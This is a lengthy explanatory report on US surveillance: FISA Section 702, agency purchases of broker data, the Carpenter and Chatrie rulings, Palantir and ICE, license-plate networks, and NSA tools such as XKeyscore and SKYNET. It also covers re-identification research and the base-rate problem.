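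The Brennan Center calculates that the current certification runs until March 17, 2027. If Congress passes nothing by then, the government will generally need an individual order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It could hardly do this for 350,000 targets, many of whom would not meet the standard. Collection abroad under Executive Order 12333 would continue. In June two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to identify what intelligence it might lose and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

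Three senior officials, including the Attorney General and the head of the CIA, urged Congress in a joint November letter to restore the law. They warned that delay would endanger lives at home and American troops abroad, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Supporters wanted to act before the new Congress, with its Democratic majorities, met in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, favored renewal before January because he expected "a very different 702" to emerge afterwards. More than 25 civil society groups opposed the plan. They wanted a separate debate, a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages, and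 an end to the government buying personal data from brokers when it would otherwise need a court order to obtain it. As of November 18, negotiators had not settled whether the defense bill would include the renewal.

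## How companies track people and governments buy the data

American agencies can also get records about people by buying them. Companies collect many of these records to sell advertising. Data brokers then gather personal data from many sources and sell it to anyone who will pay. Agencies usually buy a phone's location history without asking a judge, although police would generally need a warrant to demand the same history from the phone company.

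### One location record

Suppose a nurse in Phoenix opens a free weather app outside her hospital. She has let it use her location to show the local forecast. The app now has her coordinates and her phone's advertising identifier, a string of characters that lets advertisers recognize the same phone in different apps without knowing whose it is. Since 2021 Apple has made apps ask before using the identifier to track people, and many people refuse. The app may also contain ready-made code from another company, which can send her coordinates straight to that company. The United States has no general federal privacy law covering this data collection. About twenty states have their own privacy laws, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

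To fill its advertising space, the app sends a request to an advertising exchange, which auctions the space in a fraction of a second. The request may include the phone's model, identifier and location, so that bidders can decide how much to offer to show the nurse an advertisement. Many companies receive this information, although only one wins the auction. The exchanges' contracts generally forbid losing bidders from keeping the data for other purposes. In December 2024 the FTC accused the broker Mobilewalla of keeping it anyway, in the agency's first case over data taken from advertising auctions.

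A broker combines the nurse's record with others from the same phone. The broker doesn't need her name to identify her, because few people spend their nights at her address and their days at that hospital. The broker's customers include other brokers, retailers choosing a site for a shop, and investors counting shoppers. A 2024 federal law bans brokers from selling sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control, but it doesn't restrict sales to the US government.

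A government contractor may then license the data and add a search tool. The nurse has probably never heard of any company in this chain except the one that made the weather app. The tool lets an analyst draw a shape around the hospital on a map, see which phones were inside it on a given day, and trace one of them to its owner's home. The agency's own rules apply, and its lawyers may have to approve the purchase. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 bars phone companies and many online services from voluntarily giving customers' records to the government. It generally doesn't cover a broker, because the broker never provided the nurse with phone or email service.

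### What the large platforms keep

Large platforms collect far more than location data. In December 2020 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Amazon, to explain what they did with personal data. Its staff published their findings in September 2024. The FTC said the companies had engaged in "vast surveillance" of consumers, could keep much of the data indefinitely, and supplemented it with information from brokers. Some did not delete everything when users asked them to. The companies also fed personal information into algorithms and AI systems, and people had little or no way to opt out. Godoy reported for Reuters that the companies held data on people who did not use their services, and that some could not identify all the ways they collected and used data. All five commissioners, from both parties, voted to issue the staff's report.

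Many of these companies earn most of their revenue from targeted advertising. They mostly sell advertisers the chance to reach a type of person, which gives them a reason to keep the underlying records to themselves. Agencies that want a particular user's messages therefore usually have to serve a legal demand, as they do under PRISM. They can buy other data on the open market, such as location histories, address records and profiles that brokers have assembled.

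### The third-party doctrine and *Carpenter*

Courts have generally decided whether something counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment by asking whether the government intruded on something a person could reasonably expect to keep private. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose much of this protection when they give information to a company, a rule called the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court reasoned that a man had voluntarily given his checks and deposit slips to his bank and had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man dialed on his home phone. The government later relied on *Smith* to defend the NSA's collection of nearly everyone's phone records.

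The third-party doctrine made more sense when a customer gave a company a limited set of facts for a definite purpose. A mobile phone produces a record whenever it connects to a cell tower, whether or not its owner is thinking about it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating robberies at Radio Shack stores had obtained a suspect's tower records without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this was a search. It declined to apply the older cases because the records revealed far more than a list of dialed numbers, and because people do not really choose to share them, since it is hard to live without a phone.

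*Carpenter* also addressed the tracking of past movements. Detectives who wanted to follow a car in 1980 had to pick the driver first and then pay people to tail it. With phone records, they could choose a suspect afterward and reconstruct months of movements at little cost. The majority nevertheless kept the decision narrow. It left open whether police could obtain less than seven days of records without a warrant, and it said it was not considering collection for foreign affairs or national security.

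### *Chatrie* and the geofence

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) began with the robbery of a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019. Security footage appeared to show the robber talking on a phone, but the police had no suspect. They got a geofence warrant, which requires a company to report which phones were in a given place at a given time. This one covered a circle with a 150-meter radius that included a church.

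Google first supplied location data, without names, for 19 phones that had been inside the circle within half an hour of the robbery. The officers picked nine, and Google gave them two hours of movements for those phones, including movements outside the circle. The officers then asked for the names behind three of them, one of which was Okello Chatrie's. The warrant contained very little about how the officers should choose the phones.

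Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018, and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court opinion. The data came from an optional feature called Location History, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes to within roughly 20 meters and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. The cell tower records in *Carpenter* placed the suspect only within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles.

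On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled six to three that the police had conducted a search. The government had argued that two hours of data reveal little about a person's life. Justice Elena Kagan answered for the majority that even one visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defense lawyer may be private, and that a short search is still a search. Officers with access to a record of everybody's movements lose little by requesting only the two hours that interest them.

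The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn Location History on. Kagan replied that Google had repeatedly pressed people to turn it on and had warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google had not told them how often it would record their location. She added that nearly everything on a smartphone, including sending an email, requires some kind of consent. The U.S. Supreme Court concluded that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

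Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have treated the location history as Chatrie's personal property. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, predicted that the ruling would "send seismic waves" through Fourth Amendment law, as CyberScoop reported. He also thought it would make no difference to Chatrie himself. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, and a lower court may still admit the evidence because the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. Google had already stopped keeping Location History on its own servers in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants.

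### Why agencies hold that they can buy

*Chatrie* concerned data that the police had forced a company to hand over. The Court said nothing about data that a company sells willingly.

The most detailed official account of these purchases is ODNI (2022), a report by a panel of outside advisers to Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence. The report is dated January 2022 and became public in June 2023. According to the report, intelligence agencies treat information that anyone can buy as "publicly available", like a newspaper, and therefore apply looser rules to it. The CIA's guidelines classify gathering public information as one of the least intrusive techniques, which officers should try first. The panel pointed out that buying data on a large population may invade privacy more than targeting one person does.

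The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Congress in January 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for purchased data. It was paying another agency to buy phone location data from around the world. The DIA kept the data from American phones in a separate database, which staff could search only with approval from the agency's lawyers, compliance office and senior leaders. They had received that approval five times in two and a half years.

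The panel took no position on whether the DIA was right about the law, but it suggested several arguments that might support the agency's view. Some purchased data, such as topographical maps, raise no privacy issue. *Carpenter* may not cover other data, in which case the rule for bank records would still apply. Courts might also make an exception for intelligence work. The company holding the data might also be able to consent to a search, much as one occupant of a house can let the police in when the other is not there to object.

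*Chatrie* makes the comparison between phone locations and bank records much harder to defend, but the argument about consent is more open. Kagan's opinion describes the police as intruding on privacy when they "demand" location data, which does not describe a purchase from a willing seller. But she also wrote that a company cannot freely pass a user's private information to the government merely because the user needed its service. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, the privacy lawyers Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) argue that payment should therefore make no difference. They expect the government to keep buying the data. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has argued that the Fourth Amendment does not apply to location data tied to advertising identifiers instead of phone numbers. Laperruque and Ringrose call this claim spurious because buyers can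 often work out who owns the phone.

Courts may not settle this soon, because people rarely learn that an agency has bought their data and so few are in a position to sue. The same difficulty arose in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*. Even Chatrie, who knew what the police had done, waited seven years for a ruling.

### The case for buying

Much of what agencies buy is unremarkable. ODNI lists contracts for subscriptions to the defense publisher Jane's and to a banking directory. Analysts at the Department of Homeland Security used a database of academic papers to find foreign researchers in the United States with unreported links to their home country's military. They also used CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters database of addresses and public records, to find out which of several similar people a record described. Officials say this reduces the risk of investigating the wrong person. NSA analysts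 used commercial data on web addresses to find 49 more internet addresses associated with a hacking operation. Purchased location data can also help establish that a target is outside the United States, as Section 702 requires.

Supporters of these purchases also object to a rule that would stop the FBI from buying data that an advertiser or a foreign intelligence service can obtain. The Biden administration made this argument in 2024 when it opposed a bill to restrict such purchases. Foreign access is a danger, since the data on sale can reveal where American soldiers and intelligence officers live. But it is a less convincing reason to leave the data on sale, because Congress could restrict the brokers as well as the agencies.

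The panel had no doubt that purchased data were valuable, but it urged the agencies to publish more examples. It was much more critical of the agencies' controls. They did not know how much commercial data they had, and an attempt to find out in early 2021 had not produced reliable results, so the panel worked from samples. It warned that a buyer could use phone data to identify everyone at a protest, and observed that no government would have been allowed to make billions of people carry tracking devices.

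In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that ICE, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and the Secret Service had used phone location data without completing the required privacy reviews. The inspector general also learned that an employee had used the data to track coworkers. In May 2024 Haines's office published common principles for handling sensitive purchased data. ODNI (2024) acknowledged that facts that seem harmless separately can raise serious privacy concerns when agencies combine them and analyze them with better tools. The principles call for safeguards and record-keeping but don't require a warrant.

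### The FBI's testimony and the bills in Congress

In March 2023, FBI Director Christopher Wray told the Senate that, as far as he knew, the bureau was not then buying location data derived from internet advertising. On March 18, 2026, Senator Ron Wyden read that statement to Wray's successor, Kash Patel. Wyden asked whether it was still true and whether Patel would commit to not buying Americans' location data, according to Gizmodo's *Kash Patel Admits the FBI Is Buying Private Data on Americans*.

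Patel made no such commitment. "We do purchase commercially available information that's consistent with the Constitution," he said under oath (quoted in FedScoop, 2026), adding that it had produced valuable intelligence. Many headlines reported this as an admission that the FBI buys location data. MediaPost's *Sen. Wyden Calls For Law Prohibiting Feds From Buying Consumer Data* more carefully attributes that reading to Wyden. The reading is natural because Wyden had asked about location data, but Patel did not say so explicitly. He also did not say how much data the bureau bought or how many Americans it covered.

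Senator Tom Cotton defended the purchases, according to The Washington Times (2026). The security writer Uren (2026) argued in *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash* that the danger of the government abusing purchased data, which had been theoretical, now felt more immediate. Purchased data was also among the subjects the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about in 2026.

Congress has come close to restricting these purchases once. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. It would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it.

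Wyden and the Republican senator Mike Lee tried again in March 2026 with the Government Surveillance Reform Act. The Office of Representative Zoe Lofgren, one of its sponsors in the House, says the bill would ban the federal government from buying Americans' data from brokers and require a warrant to search for Americans' messages collected under Section 702. It would also renew Section 702 for four years, a concession to the program's supporters. A second bill, the SAFE Act, which Lee sponsored with the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, would also address data purchases, according to POGO's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now*.

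House leaders chose a different bill, a three-year renewal without the warrant requirement. The House passed it 235 to 191 in April, as Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026) reports, but the Senate declined to take it up. The Government Surveillance Reform Act was still in committee in June, according to BillTrack50 (2026), and Congress had not enacted it by mid-November. Montana passed a law in 2025 that stops its police from buying sensitive data they would otherwise need a warrant or subpoena to obtain.

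### Merging the government's own records

The government also holds a great deal of data that people had to supply. On March 20, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another and to seek access to data from state programs that receive federal money. The stated aim was to stop waste and fraud. Congress's auditors had estimated in 2024 that fraud cost the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. An agency that can check another's records can more easily notice payments to people who have died. Economists had made a similar case for the National Data Center in the 1960s.

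Court filings show that officials soon used shared records for immigration enforcement:

- **Tax records.** In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to help ICE find people it wanted to deport. ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people that summer, and the IRS supplied about 47,000. A federal judge halted the sharing in November, finding that it probably broke the law on taxpayer confidentiality. In February 2026 an IRS official told the court that the agency had mishandled some of the disclosures.
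- **Medicaid.** Federal health officials gave the Department of Homeland Security data on people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. About twenty states sued. In December 2025 a judge allowed ICE to receive basic details from those states, such as addresses, about immigrants without legal status, but not their health records. He relied partly on an older law that lets immigration authorities request such information from other agencies.
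- **Social Security.** In June 2025 the Supreme Court let the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team that Trump had set up, use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. The Justice Department admitted in January 2026 that members of the team had shared data through an outside server without the agency's approval. One had also signed an agreement with an advocacy group that was looking for evidence of voter fraud. The filing did not establish that the group had received any records.

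The broadest new system is an expansion of SAVE, which agencies had long used to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. In 2025 the government connected it to Social Security records so state officials could check the citizenship of many people at once, including people born in the United States. Several states ran their voter lists through it. Officials describe SAVE as a way to keep noncitizens from voting. Local election officials found that it had wrongly flagged some citizens, often because Social Security had not recorded their naturalization.

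Critics see these projects as parts of a single national database. SAVE partly supports that view because it can look up most Americans. But the court records describe separate exchanges with different legal justifications, and judges have blocked some and allowed others. The records do not establish that one system holds everyone's tax, health and immigration files together. Critics can reasonably infer that such a system has become easier to build, because officials have removed some of the barriers between agencies and called the rest a problem.

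### Palantir and ICE

Much of the argument concerns Palantir, an American company that makes software for combining and searching an organization's records. ICE has used Palantir's case management system since the 2010s. In April 2025 the agency added about $30 million to Palantir's contract to pay for a new system called ImmigrationOS. In its published justification, ICE says the new system should help staff choose whom to arrest, track in near real time who has left the country, and manage each case through to deportation. The priorities ICE names include violent criminals, gang members and people who have overstayed visas.

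In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, based on a user guide. ELITE shows possible targets on a map and opens a file on each person, with a score for how likely an address is to be current. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department. An ICE officer described the tool similarly in a court case in Oregon. The guide and the officer's account are good evidence of how ICE plans arrests, but they do not show how often the addresses are wrong.

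The New York Times reported in May 2025 that Palantir's growing work for several agencies could help the administration merge data on Americans. Palantir denied that it was building a master list, and said that each customer controlled its own data and decided who could see it. Both accounts may be accurate, because agencies can keep separate databases while using software that would make them easy to connect if the government decided to.

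ICE and CBP also buy data. Reader Supported News' *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI’s Warrantless Wiretap Access* describes a $22.8 million contract for CLEAR, larger agreements with the data broker LexisNexis, and purchases of phone location data through brokers such as Pen-Link. In February 2026, CBP's Border Patrol also gained access to Clearview AI, whose facial recognition system searches more than 60 billion images copied from the internet.

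### License-plate networks

Cameras beside roads and on police cars photograph passing vehicles, and software records each plate number with the time and place. A large network can collect enough sightings of a car to show where its driver sleeps, works and worships. In 2018, ICE began buying access to a database that Vigilant Solutions had built from billions of sightings, many of them recorded by private companies looking for cars to repossess.

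Flock Safety, a newer company, rents cameras to thousands of police departments and lets them search data from one another's cameras. In 2025, 404 Media obtained search logs showing that local officers had run searches for immigration enforcement, although ICE had no contract with Flock. The company then acknowledged running pilot programs with CBP and ICE's investigative branch, and said it had paused them. A town that rented cameras to find stolen cars could therefore help federal agents find immigrants without having decided to. Police who use the network cite kidnappings and murders it has helped them solve.

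The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the Border Patrol also used plate readers far from the border to look for suspicious travel patterns. An algorithm flagged drivers because of their routes, and local police then stopped some of them for minor traffic violations. The agency began with everybody's movements and searched them for suspects, so the program is mass surveillance in the wide sense.

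*Chatrie* may not protect these drivers. In 1983 the Court allowed police to follow a car with a radio beeper, partly because anyone could see the car on a public road. Kagan treated phones differently because people also carry them into their homes. Laperruque and Ringrose think it would make little sense to protect people inside a church while letting the government record everyone who enters. The Court has not decided whether the government needs a warrant to use a large enough network of plate cameras.

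### Which systems use AI

Most of this work uses ordinary database software to match names, numbers or addresses across sets of records. The documented uses of AI cover only part of this work, though journalists often call all of it AI.

| System | What the software does | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| IRS and Medicaid exchanges | Finds addresses for listed people | Ordinary record matching |
| SAVE | Checks citizenship by Social Security number | Ordinary record matching |
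| Palantir case management | Combines, searches and tracks case files | Mainly database software |
| Phone location tools | Shows which phones were inside an area | Mainly database and map searches |
| License-plate readers | Reads plates in photographs | Image recognition, then database searches |
| Clearview AI | Finds faces that resemble a photograph | AI image recognition |
| ICE tip processing | Summarizes and translates tips from the public | Large language models |

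The last entry comes from the Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 list of AI uses. ICE receives written tips through a public form and a telephone line, and staff used to read and sort them by hand. Since May 2025, a Palantir tool has used commercial language models to translate tips written in languages other than English and put a short summary at the top, so investigators can find urgent ones sooner.

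## How records were linked and analyzed before language models

A single phone record reveals little until someone connects it to others. Long before 2022, agencies and researchers did this by following links from one person to the next, searching stored traffic by keyword, matching anonymous records to named ones, and scoring whole populations by their behavior.

### Contact chaining

Contact chaining means starting from one person's records and following the links to that person's contacts, then to the contacts' contacts. In the phone-records program, NSA analysts called the starting number the seed and each step away from it a hop.

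Suppose the seed belongs to a man the FBI suspects of raising money for al-Shabaab, and every number in the chain has 40 contacts who have not appeared in it before. The first hop reaches 40 numbers, the second adds 1,600 (40 × 40), and the third adds 64,000 (40 × 40 × 40), for a total of 65,640. Most of these people have never spoken to the suspect or to anyone he has called. Someone at the third hop might be the dentist of his landlord's sister.

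| Hop | New numbers at 40 contacts each | New numbers at 75 contacts each |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 75 |
| Second | 1,600 | 5,625 |
| Third | 64,000 | 421,875 |

The right-hand column follows the example in the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2014 report on the program. Until that year, the rules allowed three hops, so an analyst who searched for one suspicious number could see the complete calling records of everyone at the first two hops, including their calls to the people at the third.

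At first an analyst had to run each search by hand. In 2012 the FISA court approved an automated method. Software regularly followed every approved seed out to three hops and copied the results into a separate database called the "corporate store". Analysts needed suspicion of terrorism to search the original database, but they could search the copy for any valid foreign intelligence purpose. The court's orders did not require the NSA to log those searches for auditors. The agency had used about 300 seeds in 2012, and the board calculated that if each number had 75 contacts, the store would hold records involving more than 120 million numbers.

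That figure is an illustration, because nobody outside the government knows how large the store was. Friends tend to share contacts, which makes real chains smaller than simple multiplication gives, but some phone numbers, such as those of a voicemail service or a busy pizza restaurant, connect thousands of strangers. In 2016 Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University used volunteers' phone logs to estimate that two hops from a typical seed would reach about 25,000 people, compared with 1,640 if everyone had 40 contacts and none overlapped.

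President Obama cut the limit from three hops to two in January 2014, and the USA Freedom Act kept it there. If each person has 40 contacts, the change removes about 97 percent of the people in the chain. Even with the two-hop limit, a statement in the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2020 report says it is reasonable to assume that most of the 19 million numbers in the 2018 records belonged to second-hop contacts. The statement also defends chaining, citing board members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze, who argued that following several hops can add significant value to national security investigations. It suggests that records of who contacted whom may matter more as encryption hides what they said.

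### Searching with XKeyscore

Contact chaining requires a number to start from, but the NSA also had a system, XKeyscore, for searching internet traffic when analysts knew much less. Greenwald (2013) described it in *XKeyscore*, based on the agency's training slides. By 2008, the system ran on more than 700 servers at about 150 sites around the world. Each site kept everything it captured, usually for three to five days for content and about 30 days for metadata. Some sites took in more than 20 terabytes a day and could hold it for only 24 hours.

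As the traffic arrived, software picked out email addresses, phone numbers, usernames and chat contacts and filed them in an index. A search for someone's email then went roughly as follows:

1. The analyst typed the address into an on-screen form, with a range of dates and a short written justification.
2. The system returned a list of matching messages.
3. The analyst chose which ones to open in a separate reading program.
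4. Anything of lasting interest could go into another database, such as Pinwale, which kept material for up to five years.

Analysts could also search by keyword, language or browser type. Much of what people do online involves no login, so a search for a known email address would miss it. *XKEYSCORE* (Marquis-Boire, Greenwald and Lee, 2015) describes a query named "germansinpakistn", which looked for people in Pakistan who visited certain German-language message boards. Such a search starts with a behavior and finds suspects who match it. The NSA relied partly on cookies, the small files that websites and advertisers place in a browser to recognize it later, to work out which traffic belonged to the same person. The agency therefore benefited from commercial tracking without having to buy anything.

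In his first video interview, Snowden said that from his desk he could "wiretap anyone", even the President, given a personal email address. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, replied that he was lying. The training slides support Snowden on the technology, because they show no step at which a judge or supervisor had to approve a search in advance. This does not mean he could have read anyone's mail at will, because the law still forbade targeting Americans this way and the system held only traffic that had passed one of its collection points, usually within the past few days.

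The NSA said that only staff who needed XKeyscore for their work had access to it, and that auditors could check every search. Kurt Opsahl, a lawyer at the EFF, concluded from the documents that the agency enforced its rules by auditing searches afterward rather than blocking improper ones. These accounts are compatible. Audits can deter improper searches and lead to punishment, but they take place after the analyst has seen the results.

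One slide credited XKeyscore with the capture of 300 terrorists by 2008. Outsiders cannot check the number because the published documents do not list the cases, though they do describe individual successes. The system recorded a senior al-Qaeda figure, Atiyatallah, searching the web for his own aliases. In a case unrelated to terrorism, analysts used XKeyscore to obtain the talking points that UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon had prepared for a meeting with Obama.

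The slides warned analysts that searching the whole database for words in the content would return more than they could read, and recommended narrowing the search with metadata first.

### Machine transcription of speech

Phone calls were harder to search than emails, because somebody had to listen to them. Thomas Drake, who worked at the NSA until 2008 and later became a whistleblower, said the agency wanted to make more use of the calls it was collecting after September 11, but "there weren't enough ears". The Intercept's *The Computers Are Listening* quotes him and describes how the agency turned to speech recognition.

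In 2004 the NSA introduced a prototype called RHINEHART, which searched recorded calls for spoken words. *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now!* (Picone, 2006), an article in the agency's internal newsletter, calls the idea "Google for Voice". Analysts looking for bomb-makers could search for "detonator" or "hydrogen peroxide" in new calls and in months of old ones. Persian-speaking analysts who searched for "negotiations" or "America" found a call in which an important Iranian target discussed the formation of Iraq's new government. A larger system, Voice RT, able to index a million recordings a day, was due to start work in Baghdad in September 2006.

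Joseph Picone was promoting his own office's work, and a British assessment gives a more sober picture. MI5, the domestic security service, had asked the SIRDCC Speech Technology Working Group, made up of government specialists, how good speech-to-text technology was. *SIRDCC Speech Technology WG assessment of current STT technology* (2009) compares three commercial systems on intercepted calls, mostly between people with Northern Irish accents. It uses the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and invented words divided by the number of words spoken. The best system had an error rate of 60 percent and got 45 percent of the words right. The worst had an error rate of 101 percent, which is possible because invented words count as errors.

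In one sample, a man says he will expect a call "maybe some time thursday morning". The best speech-to-text system, in the version its maker delivered in 2007, transcribed the end of that passage as "the coma mission and mourn". GCHQ had used this system since about 2004 and found that its unaided transcripts had no value.

GCHQ also adjusted the same software for a much simpler task, listening for digits. It reliably detected Caribbean drug runners reading out phone numbers, even though its error rate on ordinary speech was above 100 percent, because it only had to detect whether someone was saying a number. Better transcripts required more training material, and accurate human transcription of intercepted calls cost about £1,500 per hour of speech. GCHQ also had trouble persuading its analysts to suggest words to search for.

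The Intercept concluded in 2015 that the NSA had entered "the era of bulk listening". The documents support this for keyword searches in war zones and parts of Latin America. They do not show how much the NSA used the technology on Americans' calls, or that it could produce good transcripts of ordinary conversation. Dan Kaufman, an official at the Pentagon's research agency, said of such transcription that year that "we are not very good at that".

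People who studied these systems disagreed about whether software that monitors calls invades privacy. Kim Taipale, who ran a technology policy center, thought software flagging suspicious calls might be less invasive than human listeners, who can misuse what they hear. Jay Stanley of the ACLU replied that people care about the consequences of being overheard, which may be the same whether software or a person monitors the call.

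### SKYNET and the base-rate problem

Officials had defended the American phone-records program by pointing out that every search began with a number already under suspicion. Abroad, the NSA experimented with a method that needed no such starting point. NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of slides, describes an attempt to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders by examining the metadata of about 55 million phones in Pakistan. According to the slides, the method looked for people who used their phones as couriers did, rather than following calls from known suspects.

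The NSA had seven phones that it believed belonged to couriers. For each phone in the country, it could measure 80 characteristics, such as how often the phone moved between cell towers and how many calls it received a day. The agency scored phones using a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines the results of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about those characteristics. To test the method, the agency left out one courier's phone at a time, trained the program on the other six and 100,000 random phones, and checked whether the phone it had left out received a high score.

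When set to miss half the couriers, the program wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the other phones. The team then added more training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 percent.

Both rates are low, but there were 55 million phones, and very few can have belonged to couriers. Nobody has published the true number of couriers, so suppose there were 1,000.

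| | First version | Version with more training examples |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 0.18% | 0.008% |
| Other people flagged | about 99,000 | about 4,400 |
| Couriers flagged | 500 | 500 |
| Share of flagged people who are couriers | about 0.5% | about 10% |

This is the base-rate problem, in which the people an agency is looking for are so rare that even a small error rate among everyone else produces more false alarms than correct identifications. The last row of the table shows precision, the share of a system's identifications that are correct. If the country had only 100 couriers, the better version's precision would fall to about 1 percent. Recall, the share of true cases that the system finds, is 50 percent in both columns.

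The NSA can reduce false alarms by flagging fewer people, but then it misses more couriers. It can also improve the program, as it did here. The new rate of 0.008 percent would have to be far lower before most of the people flagged were couriers. The sample of 100,000 phones was too small to measure such a rate well, since even 0.008 percent of it is only eight phones.

The seven couriers were an even weaker basis for estimating how many the program would miss. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people* reports that Patrick Ball, a statistician who analyzes data on human rights abuses, thought random forests were a good method but considered the training data insufficient and unrepresentative and the testing inadequate. For the additional examples, analysts had kept only phones whose travel they found "interesting", so they were partly teaching the program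 their own idea of how a courier travels.

The team also ran the program on all 55 million phones. Of the 100 phones with the highest scores, six were already under NSA surveillance. Picking 100 phones at random would have found an average of 0.13, so the program did 46 times better than chance. That is a real improvement for an analyst deciding where to look next. But a phone under surveillance does not necessarily belong to a courier, and the slides do not show who owned the other 94.

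Another slide shows the highest-scoring phone among those that had traveled to both Peshawar and Lahore. The NSA believed it belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, and the slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda. Zaidan denied this. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and his job required travel to meet militants and their contacts. The program may have measured his behavior correctly, because reporters and couriers can produce similar records.

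In 2016 some news reports suggested that the program might have caused the deaths of thousands of innocent people in drone strikes. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* notes that the journalist Martin Robbins disputed that account in The Guardian. The slides call the results preliminary and discuss which phones to put under surveillance, but they do not mention strikes. There was some reason for suspicion, since Michael Hayden, the former NSA and CIA director, had said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". However, he was speaking generally, and no published document connects a strike to a SKYNET score. The harm from a false alarm depended on how officials used the list. If they used it to choose phones for closer study, thousands of people lost some privacy. Using it to choose missile targets would have been indefensible at any precision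 in the table.

### Finding names in anonymous records

Organizations often publish or sell records after removing the names. Working out whom such a record belongs to is called re-identification. In the 1990s a Massachusetts agency released hospital data on state employees for research, with the names removed. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20. Six people on it had the same birth date as Governor William Weld. Three of them were men, and of those only Weld lived in his zip code, so she could pick out his medical record.

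In 2000 Sweeney estimated from census figures that 87 percent of Americans were probably just as exposed, because each had a unique combination of five-digit zip code, birth date and sex. Philippe Golle, a computer scientist, repeated the calculation in 2006 and got about 63 percent, which is still most of the country. Neither calculation needs anything more advanced than a comparison of two lists.

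People can be identified from records even after names, birth dates and zip codes are removed. In 2006 Netflix released about 100 million film ratings by 480,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It replaced names with numbers and left out personal details. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov of the University of Texas showed in 2008 that the ratings alone could identify a subscriber. Their method compares what somebody knows about a person's viewing with every record in the data. It gives more weight to obscure films, because fewer people have seen them, and accepts the best match only if it is much better than the second best. Eight ratings and their dates were enough to single out 99 percent of the subscribers, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were up to two weeks off.

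Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the anonymized ratings Netflix had released for a contest with public reviews on the Internet Movie Database, which could attach names to them. They took a sample of about 50 reviewers and found two very strong matches, but could not confirm them with Netflix. A match could expose films a person had rated privately, including ones that might suggest political or religious views. Netflix canceled a planned second contest in 2010 after a lawsuit and questions from the FTC.

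Location records are at least as distinctive. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and three colleagues studied fifteen months of phone data on 1.5 million people in a small European country. Each record gave the hour and the nearest antenna. The researchers picked random points from a person's history and counted how many other people had been in the same places at the same hours. Four points singled out 95 percent of the people, and two singled out more than half. Using larger areas or longer time intervals made people harder to single out, but only gradually.

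The team did not name anyone. Re-identifying a person from a singled-out record requires outside information, such as an address or a few dated photographs. Data brokers usually have this information, so the nurse's nights at home and days at the hospital were enough to identify her phone.

### Inferring what people had not disclosed

Officials often reassured the public that the NSA was collecting only metadata from Americans' calls. Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell tested how much this limit protected people. They recruited 823 volunteers, who installed an app that copied their call and text logs but not the content. A program using free online directories matched 32 percent of a large sample of the phone numbers to a business or a person. With some manual searching and an inexpensive commercial database, the researchers identified 82 percent of a set of 250 numbers.

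Once the researchers knew whom a volunteer had called, they could guess why. One volunteer had spoken to a cardiologist, a medical laboratory and a pharmacy, and had received calls from a heart monitor hotline. The researchers concluded that this person had an irregular heartbeat. Another had called a gun dealer that specialized in semiautomatic rifles and the support line of a company that made them, which suggested that this person owned one. Public information confirmed both conclusions. The volunteers were not a random sample of Americans, and most of their call logs probably did not contain such a revealing combination. But the study contradicts the idea that call records are harmless without the content of the conversations, because a combination of calls can reveal private facts.

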